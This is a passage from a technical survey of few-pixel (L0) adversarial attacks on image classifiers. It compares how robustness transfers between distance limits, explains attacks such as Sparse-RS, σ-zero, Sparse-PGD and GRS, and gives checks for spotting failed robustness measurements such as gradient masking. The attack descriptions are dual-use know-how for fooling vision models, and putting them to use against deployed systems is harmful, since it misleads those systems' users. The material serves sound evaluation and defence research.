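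A model that withstood every L2 change up to 7.75 would also withstand every change to 20 pixels. But it would have to tolerate a shift of about 36/255 in all 3,072 values at once, more than four times the usual L-infinity limit. Making the L2 limit large enough to cover every 20-pixel change is therefore much more demanding than requiring robustness to those changes alone.

### How the best defence depends on the limit

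A linear classifier shows why a defence against one kind of change can make a model more vulnerable to another. Suppose its score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 values, and it classifies correctly while the score is above zero. An attacker wants to lower the score as far as the limit permits. Under L-infinity, the best attack moves every value by the full 8/255, which lowers the score by 8/255 times the sum of the absolute weights. Under L0, the best attack completely changes the 20 most influential pixels.

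Compare two such classifiers. One spreads its reliance evenly, with a weight of size 0.01 on every value. The other puts a weight of size 0.1 on the 60 values of 20 pixels and ignores the rest. If all the values have room to move, the attacker can lower their scores by these amounts:

| Limit | Spread-out weights | Concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 8/255 | 0.96 | 0.19 |
| L2, 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.39 |
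| L1, 12 | 0.12 | 1.20 |
| L0, 20 pixels | 0.60 | 6.00 |

If both start with a score of 0.8, the L-infinity attack defeats only the first classifier, the L0 and L1 attacks defeat only the second, and the L2 attack defeats neither. Training a linear classifier against L-infinity attacks rewards a small total weight, even if a few pixels carry most of it. Training against L0 attacks penalises that concentration. Deep networks are more complex, and L-infinity training gives them some protection against few-pixel attacks, but the example shows that this protection is not automatic.

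### Models facing attacks they did not train against

Zhong and Liu measured how much protection carries over. They attacked CIFAR-10 models with gradient-based and black-box methods, and counted an image as misclassified if any attack succeeded. The table gives the range of accuracies, in per cent, for each kind of training.

| Trained against | Models | No attack | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
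|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 1 | 93.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| L-infinity | 4 | 84.6–92.4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| L2 | 4 | 89.8–95.2 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| L1 | 2 | 76.2–80.7 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| L0 (best method) | 1 per budget | 89.8–90.3 | 71.6 | 63.7 | 61.7 |

The results at 20 pixels broadly follow the last column of the earlier table: models tend to keep more accuracy when their training limit allows larger changes to 20 pixels. L-infinity training raises accuracy from 0.5% to more than 20% at ten pixels, but most of that gain is gone at 20.

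The ranking of L2 and L-infinity training is less certain than the ranges suggest. In one pair of models with the same training method and the same ResNet-18 network, the L2-trained model scored higher at ten pixels (30.6% against 25.0%) but slightly lower at twenty (4.9% against 6.7%). The two highest L2 scores at twenty pixels came from a larger network. The L1-trained models' lead at twenty pixels is more convincing, because they beat these larger networks despite making more mistakes on unaltered photographs. At ten pixels, though, the best L2-trained model scored between the two L1-trained ones.

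Training with an L0 attack does not guarantee robustness to L0 attacks either. Two other models, trained with an older and weaker L0 attack, kept only 2.4% and 4.5% accuracy when an attack could change twenty pixels, less than any of the models trained against another distance. The label "L0-trained" is therefore weak evidence of robustness until someone has tested the model with a strong attack.

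Earlier studies using less powerful methods had found poor transfer. Modas and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network against L-infinity attacks. Their sparse attack then had to change a median of 2.44% of the pixels (about 25), up from 1.27% (about 13) on an ordinary network. They judged this gain in robustness to be slight, and accuracy on unaltered photographs fell from 92.7% to 82.2%. Their attack is fast but not thorough. A much slower attack needed to change only 0.2% of the pixels (about two) on the ordinary network, so both 13 and 25 probably overstate how many changes an attacker needs.

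On MNIST, the best-known defence was a network that Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. Sharma and Chen (2017), in *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L1-based Adversarial Examples*, removed the limit on how much each pixel could change and fooled the network with images that looked only slightly altered. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* (2018) argued that even MNIST's simple digits were far from solved. It proposed a different model and tested it under L0, L2 and L-infinity, using a new L0 attack that tries to change as few pixels as possible.

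Croce and Hein ran four L0 attacks on MNIST networks with a budget of 15 pixels. The network from Madry and colleagues kept 96.0% accuracy under the weakest attack and 0.0% under the strongest, so it was no better than the ordinary network, which kept 3.6%. A network can withstand small changes to black-and-white digits by treating every pixel as either fully black or fully white. This cancels any change too small to move a pixel past the midpoint, but it doesn't cancel a change that flips a pixel from black to white.

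L2 training did much better on MNIST, keeping 34.0% against 39.8% for L0 training. On CIFAR-10 with ten pixels, L2 training kept 13.8% and L0 training kept 46.0%. How well robustness carries over between distances therefore depends on the data as well as the distances.

### Whether the number of changes or their size matters more

A few large changes differ from many small ones in both number and size, and an experiment by Croce and Hein helps to separate the two. They designed a second attack that could alter up to 100 pixels of a CIFAR-10 photograph, but only by making each one slightly brighter or darker. The permitted change depended on how much the neighbouring pixels varied, so that a person would be unlikely to notice it. Pixels in uniform areas, or along perfectly horizontal or vertical edges, could not change.

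| Training on CIFAR-10 | 10 pixels, any change (%) | 100 pixels, slight changes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 2.2 | 27.6 |
| L-infinity | 10.8 | 50.4 |
| L2 | 13.8 | 53.2 |
| L0 | 46.0 | 34.6 |

Both attacks change at most a tenth of the pixels, yet the L0-trained network falls from first place to third when the changes are slight. L-infinity and L2 training raised accuracy under slight changes by more than 20 points, and L0 training by only 7. In this experiment, robustness depended more on whether a model had trained on changes of a similar size than on whether those changes were sparse.

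The L0-trained network's score of 46.0% is probably too high. Zhong and Liu later trained two networks with the same L0 attack, tested them with stronger attacks, and measured only about 14% and 15% at ten pixels. This weakens the evidence that the L0-trained network was the best against large changes. The finding that L0 training gave little protection against small changes is unaffected, since a stronger attack could only have lowered the 34.6%.

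A larger and more recent comparison also tests L0-trained models against other attacks. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, scored 20 CIFAR-10 models under all four distances. Two of the models had been trained against L0 attacks that could change up to 120 pixels. For each of 1,000 photographs, a set of attacks searched for the smallest change that caused an error. Each model's curve plots the share of photographs still classified correctly against the size of the change. The score is the area under that curve, divided by the area for an imaginary model that, on each photograph, matches whichever of the 20 is most robust.

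Of the two L0-trained models, one came first under L0, with a score of 72.2%, and the other came fourth, behind an L1-trained model in third. Neither L0-trained model was among the top eleven under L1, L2 or L-infinity.

The L0-trained models' poor places under L2 and L-infinity are unsurprising, because 16 of the 20 models had trained against one of those two. Their places under L1 are more informative, because only two models in the pool had any L1 training. At least nine of the top eleven under L1 had therefore trained solely against L2 or L-infinity attacks, and they still beat both L0-trained models. This suggests that L1 training helps against few-pixel attacks much more than L0 training helps against L1 attacks.

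When Scionis and colleagues varied the L2 limit in the same study, 17 of the 20 CIFAR-10 models moved by at least five places in the ranking. Rankings at a single budget therefore call for caution, even within one distance. For example, a ranking at 20 pixels may not hold at 67, which would cover the same share of a CIFAR-10 photograph as the printed eyeglasses discussed earlier.

### Why L1 comes closest but cannot replace a pixel count

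Zhong and Liu suggest that L1 training did better than L2 or L-infinity training because L1 is the tightest convex relaxation of L0. For a black greyscale image, the smallest convex set that contains every change to at most k pixels is the set of valid images within an L1 distance of k. At the corners of this set, up to k pixels are fully white and the rest are unchanged. Every other image in the set is a weighted average of these corners, including one in which the whole picture is faintly brighter.

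L1 attacks often make large changes to a few values. On a linear classifier, the strongest L1 attack changes the value with the largest weight as far as its range allows, then moves to the value with the next largest weight, and continues until it reaches the L1 limit. The usual limit of 12 allows only 12 complete changes to single values, or four complete colour pixels, while changing 20 colour pixels completely can produce an L1 distance of 60. This difference helps to explain the gap that Croce and colleagues found between counting channels and counting pixels. Changing 24 channels produces an L1 distance of at most 24, fairly close to the distances used to train their L1 model, but changing 24 whole pixels can produce a distance of 72.

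The valid range of pixel values also makes L1 attacks less sparse, because an attack that reaches the limit on one pixel has to change others to make up the difference. Modas and colleagues tried an L1 attack that ignored the range, and it fooled an ImageNet network almost every time while altering an average of 0.037% of the pixels. When they clipped the altered values to the valid range, its success rate fell to 13%.

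An L1 limit does not require sparsity. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ₁ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, kept the L1 budget fixed and capped the change to each channel value. With their CIFAR-10 budget of 4, an attacker without a cap can use the whole budget on four values. To use the whole budget under a cap of 32/255, the attacker must change at least 32 values, and under a cap of 2/255, at least 510.

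Shirian and colleagues tested 18 combinations of attack, ordinary model and dataset, with and without a cap on the size of each change. In every combination, some cap of 32/255 or less preserved at least 95% of the attack's original success, and the median was 97%. For example, one attack on a CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 succeeded on 96.0% of images without a cap and on 92.7% with a cap of 16/255. They also compared capped and uncapped attacks that used the same total change (L1 distance). With the cap, the median size of the largest single change fell from 0.31 to 0.06, while the effective number of changed values, which equals n when n values all change by the same amount, rose from 37 to 90. Two successful attacks at the same L1 distance can therefore distribute their changes quite differently, and one may resemble an L0 attack while the other does not.

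Attacks with a cap on the size of each change succeeded more often when the cap applied during the search than when it was imposed afterward. When Shirian and colleagues let an attack finish and then reduced its large changes to 16/255, the success rate was 46.7% for one method and 3.8% for another. When both methods searched under the cap from the start, each succeeded on about 92% of images. The original perturbations depended on their large changes, but the network was also vulnerable to perturbations without them.

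Ordinary networks are vulnerable to almost any attack, so these results are better evidence about L1 attacks than about robust models. The results for adversarially trained models were mixed. On two L-infinity-trained models, one for CIFAR-10 and one for ImageNet, the stronger of two attacks lost more than 5% of its success under every cap tested. This would be expected if L-infinity training protects against small changes but leaves models vulnerable to large ones. The weaker attack lost no more than 5% under at least one cap on each model, but it succeeded on only 6.0% of ImageNet images, compared with 20.8% for the stronger attack, so it is a poor measure of that model's robustness.

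On an L1-trained CIFAR-10 model, the stronger attack succeeded on only 8.7% of images, and it kept 97% of that success when each change was capped at 32/255. Most of its successes under this L1 limit therefore did not need large changes. Yet both L1-trained models in Zhong and Liu's test fell to about 17% accuracy when an attacker could change 20 pixels completely. A good L1 score can mainly reflect how a model handles moderate changes to many values, and be a poor guide to how it handles drastic changes to a few.

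Distances between L1 and L2 do not solve this problem. They replace the squares in the L2 formula with a power p between 1 and 2, and the square root with the p-th root. Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026), in *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary ℓₚ Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, tested this range on nine networks and four datasets. They set each attack just strong enough to cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level, then measured how unevenly the change was distributed across the image. The change was most concentrated near p = 1.3, not at p = 1 as one might expect. They attribute this mainly to having used a different attack algorithm at exactly p = 1, so the peak is weak evidence about the distances themselves. Their measures also leave out tiny changes to other pixels, which an L0 limit would count in full.

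Duhme and colleagues also counted changed pixels and found that, after adversarial training on a mixture of attacks with p from 1 to 2, attacks with p near 1 had to alter almost the whole image to reach the same drop in accuracy. They conclude that adversarial training is particularly effective against sparse attacks. Their evidence supports a narrower claim, because none of their attacks limited the number of changed pixels. An attacker limited by L1 distance will spread a change across the image whenever that takes less L1 distance than concentrating it. The model may still fail against an attacker who can replace 20 pixels outright, at an L1 distance beyond the first attacker's limit.

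## Measuring L0 robustness and recognising a failed measurement

Researchers can't test every way of changing 20 pixels in a photograph, so they run attacks that search for harmful changes and report robust accuracy, the share of images the model still classifies correctly. High robust accuracy can mean that the model is robust or that the attack searched badly. For one CIFAR-10 model trained to resist few-pixel changes, robust accuracy at 20 pixels was 61.1% under one attack and 4.5% under a combination of stronger ones.

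### Four choices behind a reported figure

A fixed-budget attack tries to cause an error by changing at most a set number of pixels, such as 20, and it yields the robust accuracy at that budget. A minimum-norm attack searches for the fewest pixel changes that cause an error in each image, so a single run yields the robust accuracy at every budget. Scionis and colleagues favour minimum-norm attacks because they want the whole curve of accuracy against budget. For someone who needs only the accuracy at 20 pixels, a minimum-norm attack wastes computation by searching for fewer changes after it has already succeeded within that budget.

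The tester also has to decide whether to count pixels or channels. Zhong and Liu count pixels, Cinà and colleagues count channels, and Croce and colleagues have a version for each, so results from the three main attacks are often on different scales.

The third choice is between white-box and black-box attacks. Most black-box attacks use the model's scores for each class, but some use only the final label. One example is the attack in *SegPAR* (2026), which targets models that assign a class to every pixel. A tester who has the model's weights still has good reasons to run a black-box attack.

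The last choice is effort, which papers measure in different ways. Each iteration of a gradient attack runs the model forwards to get its scores and backwards to get its gradients. Cinà and colleagues count this as two queries. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* counts it as three units, because it counts a backward pass as two forward passes. So 10,000 iterations are 20,000 queries or 30,000 units for a gradient attack, but 10,000 of either for an attack without gradients.

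### Why the search is hard

An L0 attack has to choose positions and colours together, because the best colour for one pixel depends on which others have changed. Even if each changed pixel may take only the eight extreme colours, with every channel at 0 or 1, twenty pixels allow 8²⁰, or about 10¹⁸, colourings for each of the 5 × 10⁴¹ sets of positions. Finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard, as Cinà and colleagues note, so no known method is both exact and fast in general.

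Gradients also help less than they do under other limits. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack for L2 and L-infinity, moves the image a short way in the direction that raises the model's loss, a measure of how wrong its answer is, then moves it back to the nearest allowed image. Under a budget of k pixels, this means keeping the k largest changes and erasing the rest. After a short step, the pixels that had already changed usually still have the largest changes, so the attack rarely switches to other pixels. A long step can bring in new pixels, but the gradient is only accurate close to the current image.

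*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* shows that the gradient's prediction of the effect of changing one more pixel is wrong by at most λC/2, where C is the number of channels and λ measures how quickly the gradient itself changes. An attack that switches a pixel to an extreme colour in one move can't reduce this kind of error by taking shorter steps, as an L2 attack can.

Early attacks dealt with the difficulty in various ways:

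- The Jacobian-based saliency map attack (2016) used gradients to rank the pixels and changed the most influential ones first.
- Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack (2017) began with the result of an L2 attack and removed the changes that contributed least.
- The one-pixel attack used evolutionary search, which repeatedly varies a set of candidate changes and keeps the best.
- SparseFool treated the boundary between classes as locally flat and moved towards it along a few coordinates.
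- CornerSearch tried every pixel at each of the eight extreme colours, then combined the most effective single changes.
- PGD0 applied PGD's step-and-move-back routine directly to the pixel budget.

Each attack has a weakness as a measuring tool. SparseFool does not enforce a strict budget, and Zhong and Liu report that it becomes much weaker when they trim its changes to fit one. CornerSearch needs eight queries per pixel before it can begin combining changes, or about 401,000 for a 224-by-224-pixel ImageNet photograph. PGD0 tends to get stuck.

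### Sparse-RS

Croce and colleagues avoid gradients altogether. Their attack, Sparse-RS, follows the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other. A negative margin means that the model has made an error. With a budget of k pixels, the attack works as follows:

1. Pick k pixels at random and set each of their channels to 0 or 1 at random.
2. Restore some of these pixels to their original colours, and replace them with the same number of new pixels in random extreme colours.
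3. Run the model. If the margin has fallen, keep the new image. Otherwise return to the previous one.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, swapping fewer pixels as the search goes on, until the model makes an error or the queries run out.

Zhong and Liu started the attack with a swap setting of 80%, or 16 of 20 pixels. They also replaced the margin with cross-entropy as the measure of error, and found that their settings made the attack stronger than the original. The attack only generates candidate images that satisfy the budget, so it does not matter that the set of allowed images is not convex.

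Random search sounds wasteful, but it does not need to find the best k changes, only a good enough set. Croce and colleagues prove this for a linear model whose d features are each 0 or 1. If the attack swaps one feature at a time, the expected number of queries until all k of its changes are among the m most damaging is less than

(d − k) · k · (ln k + 2) / (m − k)

With 100,000 features, a budget of 50 and a target of the 10,000 most damaging features, this takes fewer than 3,000 queries. Measuring the effect of every feature separately would take about 100,000.

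Sparse-RS also did well on ordinary ImageNet networks. When it changed 50 pixels (0.1% of the image) using at most 10,000 queries, VGG-16, an older network, misclassified 98.2% of images and a ResNet-50 misclassified 95.8%. PGD0 reached error rates of only 87.0% and 81.2%, even though it uses the network's gradients. CornerSearch reached 82.0% and 72.0% with 600,000 queries per image, though it was tested on only 100 images. With 150 pixels, Sparse-RS fooled VGG-16 on every image it had originally classified correctly, after a median of 25 queries.

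For a square patch, the random-search attack alternates between moving the square and repainting it. Each move is to a random position within a distance that shrinks over time. Each repainting adds a smaller coloured square inside the patch, and towards the end the attack changes single channels. With a patch of 20 by 20 pixels, which covers 0.8% of an ImageNet photograph, it succeeded on 87.8% of images for VGG-16 and 79.5% for ResNet-50. A gradient-based patch attack did better on both, at 98.3% and 82.2%. The gap was larger when the attacker had to produce a particular wrong label with a 40 by 40 patch. Random search then succeeded on 72.7% of images for VGG-16 and 55.6% for ResNet-50, compared with 99.4% and 94.8% for the gradient-based attack.

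Gradient-based attacks did worse than random search on scattered pixels but better on patches. This is probably because a patch offers few positions but many colours to choose from, and gradients are much more useful for adjusting colours than for choosing positions.

A universal patch must work on images the attacker has not seen. To make one, Croce and colleagues measured the loss on 30 training images at a time, and drew new images and patch positions every 10,000 queries. Their 50 by 50 patches made VGG-16 assign 70.8% of new images to the chosen class. The best patches made with gradients on a different network did so for 3.3%. A frame around the edge of the image has a fixed position, so the attack changes only its colours. Croce and colleagues report very high success with a frame two pixels wide, though such a frame covers 1,776 pixels, or 3.5% of the image.

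### σ-zero

The L0 count is useless to a gradient attack, because it jumps from 0 to 1 when a value changes at all and is flat everywhere else. In σ-zero, Cinà and colleagues replace it with a smooth substitute:

Σᵢ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

Here δᵢ is the change to channel value i, and σ is 0.001. A change of 0.5 counts as 0.996, a change of 0.03 as 0.47, and a change of 0.003 as 0.009. The total is close to the true count when every change is either large or zero.

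The attack minimises a loss plus this smooth count divided by the number of values in the image. The loss is the margin plus 1 while the model is right and 0 once it is wrong, which leaves only the count to minimise. The attack therefore works mainly towards causing an error until it succeeds, then towards making fewer changes. If the correct label comes back, it returns to causing an error. The tester has no weight to tune between the two aims.

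With the smooth count alone, the attack changed every value slightly, and L0 counts each change in full, however small. After every step, σ-zero therefore erases all changes smaller than a threshold. The threshold starts at 0.3, rises a little whenever the model is wrong and falls a little whenever it is right. Both these adjustments and the steps shrink as the search goes on. After 1,000 steps, the attack returns the successful image with the fewest changed values.

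On an L1-trained CIFAR-10 model, σ-zero needed a median of 32 changed channel values, while the best of the equally fast minimum-norm attacks needed 52. A slower attack, which starts from an image the model already misclassifies and works back towards the original, needed 34. It took 5.3 seconds per image, compared with 0.4 for σ-zero. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, the slower attack took 232 seconds and σ-zero took 1.2. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (2025) extends the idea of a smooth count from single values to whole pixels and groups of pixels.

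### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu split the perturbation into two parts, δ = p · m. The magnitude p stores a possible change for every channel of every pixel, including pixels the attack isn't using. The mask m is 1 for the pixels in use, at most k of them, and 0 for the rest.

Finding good magnitudes for a fixed mask is an ordinary problem, since the only limit on each value is its valid range. The attack moves each magnitude by a fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss:

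p ← clip(p + α · sign(gₚ))

The mask is harder, because there is nothing between 0 and 1 for a gradient to move through. Sparse-PGD therefore gives every pixel a score s that can take any value, updates the scores by gradient, and puts the k pixels with the highest scores in the mask:

s ← s + β · gₛ / ‖gₛ‖₂

m ← 1 for the k highest scores, 0 for the rest

The gradient for a pixel's score s is gₛ = g · p · sig′(s), summed over the pixel's channels. Here g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the perturbation, p is the pixel's stored change, and sig′ is the slope of the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The product g · p estimates how much the loss would rise if the stored change were switched on. The formula leaves out the step that picks the k highest scores, since that step has no useful gradient.

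The table works through one update for a 2×2 grey image with a budget of two. The numbers are invented, but the step size follows Zhong and Liu's rule, which sets β to a quarter of the square root of the number of pixels, or 0.5 here.

| Pixel | Score | In mask | Stored change p | Gradient g | g · p · sig′(s) | New score | In new mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | yes | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.016 | 1.07 | yes |
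| 2 | 0.5 | yes | −0.5 | 0.2 | −0.024 | 0.40 | no |
| 3 | 0.4 | no | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.108 | 0.86 | yes |
| 4 | −1.0 | no | 0.6 | −0.3 | −0.035 | −1.15 | no |

The four numbers in the sixth column have a Euclidean length of 0.117. For pixel 3, dividing 0.108 by this length and multiplying by 0.5 gives 0.46, which raises the score from 0.40 to 0.86. Pixel 2's stored change lowers the loss, so its score falls and pixel 3 takes its place.

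Sparse-PGD has two versions, which use different gradients to update the magnitudes. The projected version uses g · m, which is zero outside the mask, so only the stored changes of pixels 1 and 2 would move in this example. The unprojected version uses g · sig(s), which can be nonzero outside the mask. With Zhong and Liu's step of 0.25, pixel 4's stored change would fall from 0.6 to 0.35 even though the attack is not using that pixel. The projected version improves the changes to the currently chosen pixels faster, while the unprojected version prepares other pixels for use, and neither version is always stronger.

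Small changes in the scores often don't change their order, so the mask stays the same. If the mask stays the same for three iterations in a row and the model is still right, the attack draws new random scores. Zhong and Liu tested how much each idea contributes, using an L1-trained model and 20 pixels. PGD0 without restarts left 49.4% robust accuracy. Splitting the perturbation while still updating the mask directly weakened the attack, leaving 58.0%. Adding continuous scores lowered robust accuracy to 33.9%, and adding random restarts lowered it to 18.1%.

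Sparse-AutoAttack combines the two versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS. It runs them one after another for up to 10,000 iterations each, and each attack runs only on the images that the model still classifies correctly.

### How the attacks compare

Cinà and colleagues compared σ-zero with the other attacks at fixed budgets of changed channels, and it had the highest success rate in 17 of 18 comparisons. On an ordinary ImageNet ResNet-18 with a budget of 100 channels, σ-zero succeeded on 99.7% of images, Sparse-PGD on 95.4% and Sparse-RS on 89.3%. In November 2026, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* reported quite different results from a comparison that counted changed pixels rather than channels and ran the main attacks for 10,000 iterations each. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

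| Model and pixel budget | PGD0 | σ-zero | Sparse-PGD (better version) | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary, 5 | 23.5 | 26.7 | 8.7 | 6.8 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity-trained, 20 | 21.4 | 23.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 | 7.6 | 5.0 |
| CIFAR-10, L2-trained, 20 | 15.1 | 26.9 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| CIFAR-10, L0-trained, 20 | 85.1 | 85.8 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
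| ImageNet, ordinary, 50 | 48.2 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |
| ImageNet, L-infinity-trained, 50 | 55.1 | 37.2 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |

Much of the disagreement over σ-zero arises because some comparisons counted changed channels and others counted changed pixels. Minimising the number of changed channels does not favour putting the changes in the same pixels. An attack that does this might return 25 changed channels spread over 25 pixels, which fails a 20-pixel budget even if some change to all 60 channels of 20 pixels would have worked. Cinà and colleagues also gave Sparse-RS 2,000 queries in their main comparison, against 10,000 in this one, and extra queries help random search more than they help gradient attacks. σ-zero is a good choice for a short run with a channel budget, but an attack built for pixel budgets should be used when the budget is in pixels.

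*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* introduces Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS). Like Sparse-RS, GRS swaps pixels and keeps a swap only if the real loss improves, but it uses the gradient to suggest the swaps. It favours new pixels with a high predicted effect without always taking the top ones, and it follows the ranking more closely when deciding which pixels to drop. It takes a new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient in each channel, and does not propose the same pixel again until it has accepted a swap. GRS was clearly stronger than Sparse-AutoAttack in eight of 18 settings. It was stronger or within one point in all but one, the L2-trained model in the table.

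GRS is also faster. On CIFAR-10 it took 138 to 166 seconds per 1,000 images, compared with 527 to 699 seconds for the three parts of Sparse-AutoAttack run in full. Running times rise sharply on a robust model, where many searches run to the end. In Zhong and Liu's tests on their L0-trained model, with an older graphics card, Sparse-AutoAttack took 148 minutes per 1,000 images, CornerSearch took 604 and PGD0 took 750.

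### How 61.1% became 4.5%

These two figures come from one of the models that Zhong and Liu trained with PGD0. They trained it using TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on unaltered images against consistent predictions on altered ones, and tested it with all their attacks at 20 pixels.

| Attack | Gradients | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 90.0 |
| SparseFool, trimmed to the budget | yes | 85.1 |
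| PGD0 | yes | 61.1 |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | yes | 37.9 |
| Sparse-PGD, projected | yes | 27.3 |
| CornerSearch | no | 24.1 |
| Sparse-RS | no | 4.9 |
| Sparse-AutoAttack | both | 4.5 |

PGD0 got this result because the model had learned to withstand that particular attack, not because Zhong and Liu ran it too weakly. They used 300 iterations instead of the default 20, restarted the attack five times, and also aimed it at each of the nine wrong classes.

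The error also reversed the ranking of two models. Under PGD0, this model looked much more robust than one trained against L1 attacks (61.1% versus 39.8%), but under Sparse-AutoAttack the L1-trained model was more robust (16.9% versus 4.5%). An experiment on whether robustness to scattered pixels predicts robustness to stickers could go wrong in the same way, by comparing sticker robustness with an incorrect L0 ranking.

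The MNIST model from *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* had a similar problem without any adversarial training. To classify a digit, it repeats a 50-step optimisation 1,000 times, which makes computing gradients through it impractical. Its designers therefore tested it with their own query-only attack, which left it with 69% robust accuracy at 12 pixels. Croce and colleagues ran Sparse-RS on the same model and got 45%. Both figures come from only 100 images, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

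### Gradient masking under a pixel budget

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients mislead an attack, so that the model looks more robust than it is. Adversarial training can produce it by accident, because it rewards the network for classifying the attack's images correctly. The network can do this by becoming robust, or by changing its gradients so that the attack generates harmless images.

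*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* compared the gradient's prediction for each unchanged pixel, partway through an attack, with the measured effect of changing that pixel. On nine published CIFAR-10 models trained against L2 or L-infinity attacks, the rank correlation between prediction and effect was weak but positive, from 0.11 to 0.28. On two models that Zhong and colleagues had trained against Sparse-PGD, it was −0.24 and −0.17, and the pixels that the gradient ranked highest tended to be worse choices than the ones it ranked low.

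Misleading gradients distort a robustness measurement most when the attack doesn't check whether each step helps. Sparse-PGD moves to each new perturbation whether or not the loss has improved. When GRS did the same, robust accuracy on the L0-trained TRADES model rose from 58.0% to 87.2%, even though the gradient was the same. To see why checking matters so much, suppose 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, and a 20-pixel attack succeeds once it includes ten of them. If the gradient carries no information, an attack that accepts every step can expect at most about one success in 70 million steps. An attack that swaps pixels at random and keeps only the swaps that help needs about 300 steps to succeed.

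Sparse-RS makes poor suggestions, but it can beat an attack that has more information because it tests each one on the real model. Its lead over a gradient attack does not prove that the model masks its gradients, however. Sparse-RS also beat PGD0 on ImageNet networks without adversarial training, because PGD0 handles the pixel budget badly. In other cases, gradient attacks do better. Sparse-PGD beat Sparse-RS on the L2-trained models, and it led by almost ten points on one robust ImageNet model, since random search has far more pixels to search in a larger image.

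Masking often shows up in the shape of the curve. The other L0-trained model, which used ordinary adversarial training instead of TRADES, gave these results (in per cent):

| Pixel budget | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD (better version) | 80.1 | 78.1 | 77.2 | 75.0 | 72.0 |
| Sparse-RS | 73.0 | 59.2 | 47.2 | 35.2 | 19.5 |

Sparse-RS shows that six times as many pixels do help the attacker, even though the gain measured with Sparse-PGD is surprisingly close to zero.

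Given these results, the same two L0-trained models' scores are probably too high in the ranking by Scionis and colleagues, where they came first and fourth under L0. The combined attack used for that ranking included only gradient methods, with σ-zero taking 8,500 of its 12,000 queries, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that it cannot faithfully evaluate models with masked gradients. The TRADES model may still deserve first place, because it also came first in Zhong and Liu's test at 20 pixels, which included Sparse-RS.

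### Why an attack gives only an upper limit

A successful attack proves that an image is vulnerable, and anyone can check the result by running the model. If the attack fails, the image may still be vulnerable, because the search may have missed a harmful change. Adding attacks or iterations can therefore lower the measured robust accuracy but not raise it. Showing that it cannot fall further requires a proof that covers every allowed change, such as one produced by the verification method in *FocusBranch*.

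The GRS attack has already lowered the best L0 result on CIFAR-10, the 61.7% robust accuracy that Zhong and Liu measured for their TRADES model at 20 pixels. On a 2,000-image sample, robust accuracy was 61.3% under Sparse-AutoAttack and 58.0% under GRS. An earlier version of GRS, with 23,000 steps and about the same compute as Sparse-AutoAttack, gave 55.3%, and the true figure could be lower still.

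Comparisons between models need extra care because each model's measured robustness is a separate upper limit. Scionis and colleagues suggest a way to save effort when comparing a new model with an established one. They reject the new model if an attack with few queries already gives it a lower curve than an attack with many queries gives the old one, since more queries could only make the new model look worse. This is sensible when the attack works equally well on both models. But if the old model masks its gradients, its curve may overstate its robustness, and the rejected model may be the better one.

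### Checks on a reported figure

1. **Units.** The paper should say whether the budget counts pixels or channels, and which images the percentage covers. A success rate often leaves out images that the model got wrong from the start. If an attack succeeds on 50% of the images that a 90%-accurate model classifies correctly, the robust accuracy is 45%.
2. **Kinds of attack.** A reliable test includes at least one strong gradient attack and one that uses only queries, and counts an image as misclassified if either succeeds. If the query-only attack finds many errors that the gradient attack missed, the gradient figure on its own is too high.
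3. **The attack used in training.** A high score against that attack alone is weak evidence, as the 61.1% under PGD0 shows.
4. **Several budgets.** Robust accuracy should fall steadily as the budget grows. It should reach zero when the attacker may change every pixel, because the attacker could then substitute a photograph of something else. A curve that stays almost flat suggests that the attack has failed.
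5. **More effort.** Doubling the iterations or repeating the attack from a new random start should barely change the result. Zhong and Liu found that Sparse-RS was still improving after 10,000 queries, so a figure from 1,000 or 2,000 queries may be well above what a longer run would give.
6. **Valid successes.** An attack can also make a model look too weak if it breaks the rules. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* ran the model again on every successful image, and checked that no more than k pixels had changed and that all values were between 0 and 1.
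7. **Number of images.** Attacks are slow, so many papers test only a sample. With 500 images and a robust accuracy near 50%, sampling error alone can move the result by more than four points in either direction. With all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, it is about one point. A gap of two points between models tested on different samples of 500 is no basis for ranking them.

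## Training and certifying a model against few-pixel changes

Adversarial training has raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from zero to more than 60% when an attacker may change 20 pixels. That figure depends on the attack used to measure it, so a stronger attack could lower it. Certification instead proves that changing up to a set number of pixels cannot alter the model's prediction for an image, but on CIFAR-10 that number is typically about seven.

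### Adversarial training with a pixel budget

Adversarial training looks for network weights θ that solve

min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ [ max over δᵢ of L(θ, xᵢ + δᵢ) ]

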